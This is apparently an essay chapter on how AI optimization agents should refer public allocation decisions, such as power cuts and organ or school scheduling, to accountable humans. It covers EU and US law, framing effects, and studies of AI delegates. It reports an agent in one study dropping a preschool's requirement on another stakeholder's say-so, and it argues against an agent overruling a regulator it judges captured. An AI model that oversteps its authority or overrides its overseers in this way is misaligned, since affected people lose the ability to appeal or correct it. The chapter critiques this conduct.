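Even a body with authority can decide badly. In the 1990s, private US health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments, and patients disagreed about which principles should govern those refusals. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin looked for a process that people could accept without first agreeing on the principles. Their 1997 article *Limits to Health Care* sets four conditions for such a process, and the table applies them to the UK's liver score.

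| Condition | What it requires | The UK liver score |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Anyone can find the decision and the reasons for it | The scheme's aims were public, but Sarah Meredith learned of the score by accident and was told she wouldn't understand it |
| Relevant reasons | The reasons are ones that people seeking fair terms would accept as bearing on the use of limited resources | Treating the patients in most danger first passes easily. Stopping the count at five years because the data were handy is harder to defend to a 30-year-old |
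| Appeal and revision | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | Patients had no appeal. The formula could change, but a warning about age from 2015 led to a draft recommendation only in 2025 |
| Enforcement | Some form of regulation makes sure the first three conditions are met | The organization that runs the scheme also ran the review, and its own managers make the final decision |

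The score did worst on appeals, and a better survival model would not have fixed that. The second condition is also weaker than it looks. It rules out some reasons, such as favoring a donor's relatives for money, but it allows both "save those in most danger" and "give people the most extra years", which lead to different choices of patients.

Daniels and Sabin thought that meeting the conditions could make even a private insurer's decisions legitimate. Lazar's example of the Oversight Board suggests otherwise, since a company can publish its reasons and hear appeals even though it appointed itself. This disagreement matters far more for a software company whose model ranks patients than for a public transplant service. The transplant service already has a mandate, but the company could meet all four conditions without anyone having authorized it to rank patients.

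### What the law required in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. As adopted in 2024, the list includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, and systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for dispatching ambulances, fire crews and police. An agent that disconnects circuits to prevent a collapse looks like a safety component, but one that only drafts a plan for an engineer may not be. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

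None of the high-risk duties applied yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for the systems in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the change as covering critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

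Once the duties apply, developers will have to build high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid trusting them too readily, override them and shut them down. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. "Authority" here means the power to intervene in the system. An engineer who can stop the system could satisfy the rule without having the right to decide which neighborhood loses power.

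The Act's impact assessment comes closer to the incidence table. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe the groups likely to be affected, the risks to their fundamental rights, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. But the 2024 text exempts critical infrastructure. A public hospital would have to assess an emergency triage tool, while a utility would not have to assess a tool used to decide who loses power. The same exemption applies to the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions.

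In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the health department applied this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, whether or not they use AI. It required hospitals to start making reasonable efforts by May 1, 2025 to find tools that use any of those traits as an input and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. A separate 2024 rule on disability barred recipients of federal health funding from denying care based on measures that place a lower value on extending a disabled person's life. The department rewrote its section 1557 rules in 2020 and again in 2024, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on these details.

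A hospital carrying out its duty to search for tools could miss the problem with creatinine in the SOFA triage score if it looked only for race among the inputs, because creatinine isn't a measure of race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to notice the effect first. These laws also leave most of the choice open. They restrict how a hospital may rank patients but don't specify whether it should save the most lives or the most years of life.

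### What a referral should contain

Take the utility with three areas, where a regulator has approved equal rotation and the agent has found cheaper plans. Suppose area A has 12,000 households, B has 8,000 and C has 6,000. The next shortage is expected in three weeks. The agent could put this table before the regulator:

| Plan | Hours dark in A, B, C | Dollar loss | Household-hours without power | Beats the current plan if a household-hour is worth |
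|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rotation (current plan) | 2, 2, 2 | $600,000 | 52,000 | – |
| Spare C | 3, 3, 0 | $540,000 | 60,000 | Less than $7.50 |
| Cut only A | 6, 0, 0 | $480,000 | 72,000 | Less than $6 |
| Spare A | 0, 3, 3 | $660,000 | 42,000 | More than $6 |

The last column gives the dollar value per household-hour that each plan implies, on top of the surveyed dollar losses. Compared with rotation, sparing C saves $60,000 and adds 8,000 household-hours without power, so a regulator who prefers it values a household-hour at less than $7.50. To prefer rotation to both sparing C and sparing A, the regulator would have to value a household-hour at more than $7.50 and less than $6, which is impossible. A regulator who keeps equal rotation must therefore care about equal turns for their own sake. That is a good reason, and the agent should say so in the referral instead of marking the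 plan as inefficient.

The table needs a few sentences beneath it to explain its uncertainties and omissions. The utility uses a voluntary register to count A's residents who use medical equipment, so the true number is probably higher. A's surveyed losses are low partly because its residents are poor. The plans also leave out paying a factory to shut down, because no contract exists for this. The agent should include an uncertainty in the referral if it could change the choice, and should say which option it would favor.

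The referral should end by telling a busy official what will happen if nobody answers. Equal rotation is the default and stays in force unless the regulator changes it before the shortage, so without an answer each area will lose power for two hours. The whole referral should fit on a page, with the model and data attached for anyone who wants to test them, including residents of A.

Whether the agent should add a recommendation is debatable. An official may reasonably want one from a system that has studied the problem for hours, but putting it first makes the other plans look already rejected. The agent should therefore put any recommendation after the table and state the trade-off behind it.

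### How a list of options can steer the answer

An accurate referral can still push its readers toward one plan. In the two-zone grid, the cheapest plan costs $180,000 less than the equal split. That is $6 for each of the 30,000 households, which sounds trivial. Described another way, the cheapest plan takes four hours of power from 7,500 more households in the South, while 3,750 in the North keep theirs. Both descriptions are correct, but an agent that reports only one favors one side.

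The order of decisions can matter even more. Suppose three commissioners rank the plans for the two zones like this:

| Commissioner | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut only the South | Equal split | Cut only the North |
| 2 | Equal split | Cut only the North | Cut only the South |
| 3 | Cut only the North | Cut only the South | Equal split |

By two votes to one, the commissioners prefer cutting the South to the equal split, the equal split to cutting the North, and cutting the North to cutting the South. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. If the agent puts two plans to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. An agent that compared plans two at a time, even just to simplify the meeting, would therefore be choosing the outcome. It should show the complete rankings and let the commissioners pick their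 voting rule.

An agent influences a decision most strongly when it leaves an option out, since nobody can choose a plan that isn't on the list. Lazar calls this kind of control pre-emptive because it settles in advance what is possible instead of giving orders. Caputo hopes AI will help public bodies see who wins and who loses, but warns that its framing must inform deliberation and not manipulate it.

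No presentation is completely neutral. The agent can give each loss both as a total and per affected household, and explain how it chose the shortlist. Opponents of a plan should also be able to run the model themselves and add an option. This last safeguard is probably the best, because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own bias.

### Letting people question the optimizer

A conversation can also help people move beyond a poor list of options. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested how well language-model agents could help people choose school start times. The test used a simplified version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible schedules.

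Other language models played the stakeholders: principals, parents, administrators and transportation coordinators. Each stakeholder had a hidden formula that scored a schedule on one school's start time, the largest number of students starting at once, and the average change from current times. The researchers combined 109 formulas with two styles of speech and two kinds of feedback to make 436 stakeholders. They ran 3,488 conversations between these stakeholders and various versions of the optimization agent.

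The best-designed agent found a schedule with the highest possible score in 16.7 percent of cases after a single exchange with stakeholders, and in 65.1 percent after a full conversation. Telling stakeholders to share everything at the start raised the single-exchange figure to only 26.3 percent, because they often expressed a concern only after seeing a schedule that made it worse. A regulator may react the same way, which is a reason to treat a referral as the start of a conversation.

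Most of the runs took place in the summer of 2025 and used GPT-4.1. A general chatbot without special instructions or tools succeeded 31.4 percent of the time. With the newer GPT-5, its success rate rose to 44.7 percent, still below the specially designed agent's 63.3 percent.

Conversation alone isn't a safeguard. In one exchange, an agent that could write its own code was helping the simulated principal of Everett Middle School. It suggested letting some schools go without a start time, and the principal agreed. The agent then removed the requirement that McCoppin, a preschool, have one. Drossman and colleagues treat this as a modeling error that the principal couldn't detect. It is also a problem of authority, because Everett's principal had no right to give up McCoppin's place in the timetable.

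The best-designed agent could change the model only through four fixed tools, so it couldn't break that rule. When the same principal asked for a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere, the agent reported that the average change couldn't go below 16 minutes. It then offered to relax the limit, try an earlier start for Everett, or protect a particular set of schools. When two demands conflict, a good referral similarly explains the conflict and offers options.

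Each conversation served one stakeholder, and the agent succeeded by pleasing that stakeholder alone, so the results don't show that conversation can settle a dispute between groups. The researchers deliberately built the formulas to have different best schedules. If 65 percent of the stakeholders got their favorite, many of those schedules would be incompatible, and a district can adopt only one. The simulated stakeholders could also check whether a schedule had reached their maximum score, which no real parent can do.

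### The case for letting the optimizer decide

Critics of referral and consultation have strong evidence. A US air quality standard for fine particles took three years to revise. To change one number, the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation, though the law asks for a "concise general" statement. Caputo argues that layered procedures favor organizations that can afford to use them repeatedly, and that well-funded opponents flood the record with studies so they can later sue over the agency's response. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback can take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. People bear burdens during the delay, as they did while the US publicly debated the weights for allocating kidneys.

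Procedures can also produce injustice directly. Austin's council followed an official process when it created the "Negro District" in 1928, and the city's blackout map still reflected that decision in 2021. A body can be elected, hold hearings and publish its reasons, and still place heavy burdens on people with little influence. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that democratic authorization guarantees equal power at best, not fair results. An optimizer given the same instructions for every street might treat a poor neighborhood better than a council that depends on donors from a rich one.

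Optimization can arguably improve politics. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to adjust its taxes to reduce economic inequality. They think such a system is feasible. Its main benefit to democracy would be that somebody has to state the goal precisely, which opens it to debate. A committee can promise to be "fair and efficient" for years without revealing how much of one it would give up for the other, but a formula needs that trade-off specified. Once the committee has published a price of $8 per household-hour, residents can dispute the number, and journalists can check whether the utility applied it in rich and poor areas alike.

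Mökander and Schroeder also cite research suggesting that people are more willing to obey laws and trust institutions when rules are clear and consistently applied. Automation can improve consistency by removing the discretion of officials who might favor their friends.

They still see drawbacks even when the system works well. Optimizing for economic equality pushes aside other political values that citizens might want to weigh against it. It can also replace people's sense of what they owe one another with a calculation, and it weakens their sense of governing themselves. They argue that people can use science to find the means to an end, but not to choose the end.

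A traditional optimizer stops with an error if nobody supplies a weight, so someone has to state one explicitly. This makes optimization useful to democratic debate. A language-model agent told to be "fair and efficient" will choose a weight itself and carry on, which removes that benefit unless the agent reports the weight it chose.

Slow and captured procedures need reform, but their faults don't entitle an agent to overrule a regulator it considers captured. The agent might be right in a given case, but the people of the South would then be subject to an agent they can't vote out, whose judgment they can't appeal. The agent can properly make a bad procedure harder to hide by recording which groups nobody consulted and how much each month of delay harms them.

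### Could AI delegates stand in for the public?

If consulting people takes too long, software might use simulations of them instead. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that even an accurate simulation wouldn't be enough, because no collective will exists apart from some procedure for expressing it. Polls, online platforms and AI summaries each produce a reasonable picture of what a public thinks, but each has built-in assumptions. Polls rely on the assumption that a small sample can stand for everyone. Some online platforms select statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree, which favors common ground over a majority's first choice.

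Even a perfect prediction of what people want doesn't determine what "the public" has decided, because that depends on a voting rule that somebody has to choose. Suppose a simulation of the two-zone grid correctly predicts that every household's first choice is to cut the other zone's power, its second is the equal split, and its last is to lose its own power. If each household has one vote, the 20,000 in the South outvote the 10,000 in the North, and the North loses power. If each zone can veto its least favorite plan, only the equal split remains. If votes are weighted by electricity use, the two zones tie at 40 MW each.

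Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries should suggest directions but should not be binding. They also want people to reflect on their own views in light of other people's, which a simulated person can't do for a real one.

AI delegates go further by asking people first. The largest test so far is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study with Google DeepMind. The researchers recruited 746 people in the United States to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI delegate interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

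People were most satisfied when they took part themselves, rating that method 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the delegates and 6.1 for the single AI. On fuller questionnaires, delegates closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. These results are encouraging for a method that takes so little of people's time, but even the direct discussion had only one human in it, so the study can't show how delegates compare with a real public meeting. People also changed their own budgets more when they took part, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9. Stone and Mittelstadt's point about public approval implies that a process isn't entitled to bind anyone just because participants rate it as fair.

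Delegates also gave some people more influence than others. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, a delegate pulled the final budget closer to what its side wanted if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its demands in numbers or spoke later. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. In a consultation about outages, residents who knew how to instruct their delegate, or could pay for a better one, would have an advantage. Public meetings already have some similar inequalities, but these would be harder to see.

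An earlier stage of the study may be the most relevant to political decisions. When delegates discussed open-ended policy in 1,000 trial runs, they agreed at the first opportunity every time. The researchers got lasting disagreement only when they had the delegates divide a fixed budget instead. Delegates for the North and the South might likewise agree within minutes that outages should be "fair and transparent" and never discuss who goes without power.

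Anthis and colleagues recommend using delegates to amplify people's input, not replace it. Before a hearing on outage rules, for instance, delegates could interview thousands of residents who would never attend, and an agent could sort their objections and add any missing plans to the referral. This might reveal the villagers who depend on the pump in the South. Commissioners whom the public can question and remove would still have to decide whether the village keeps its water.
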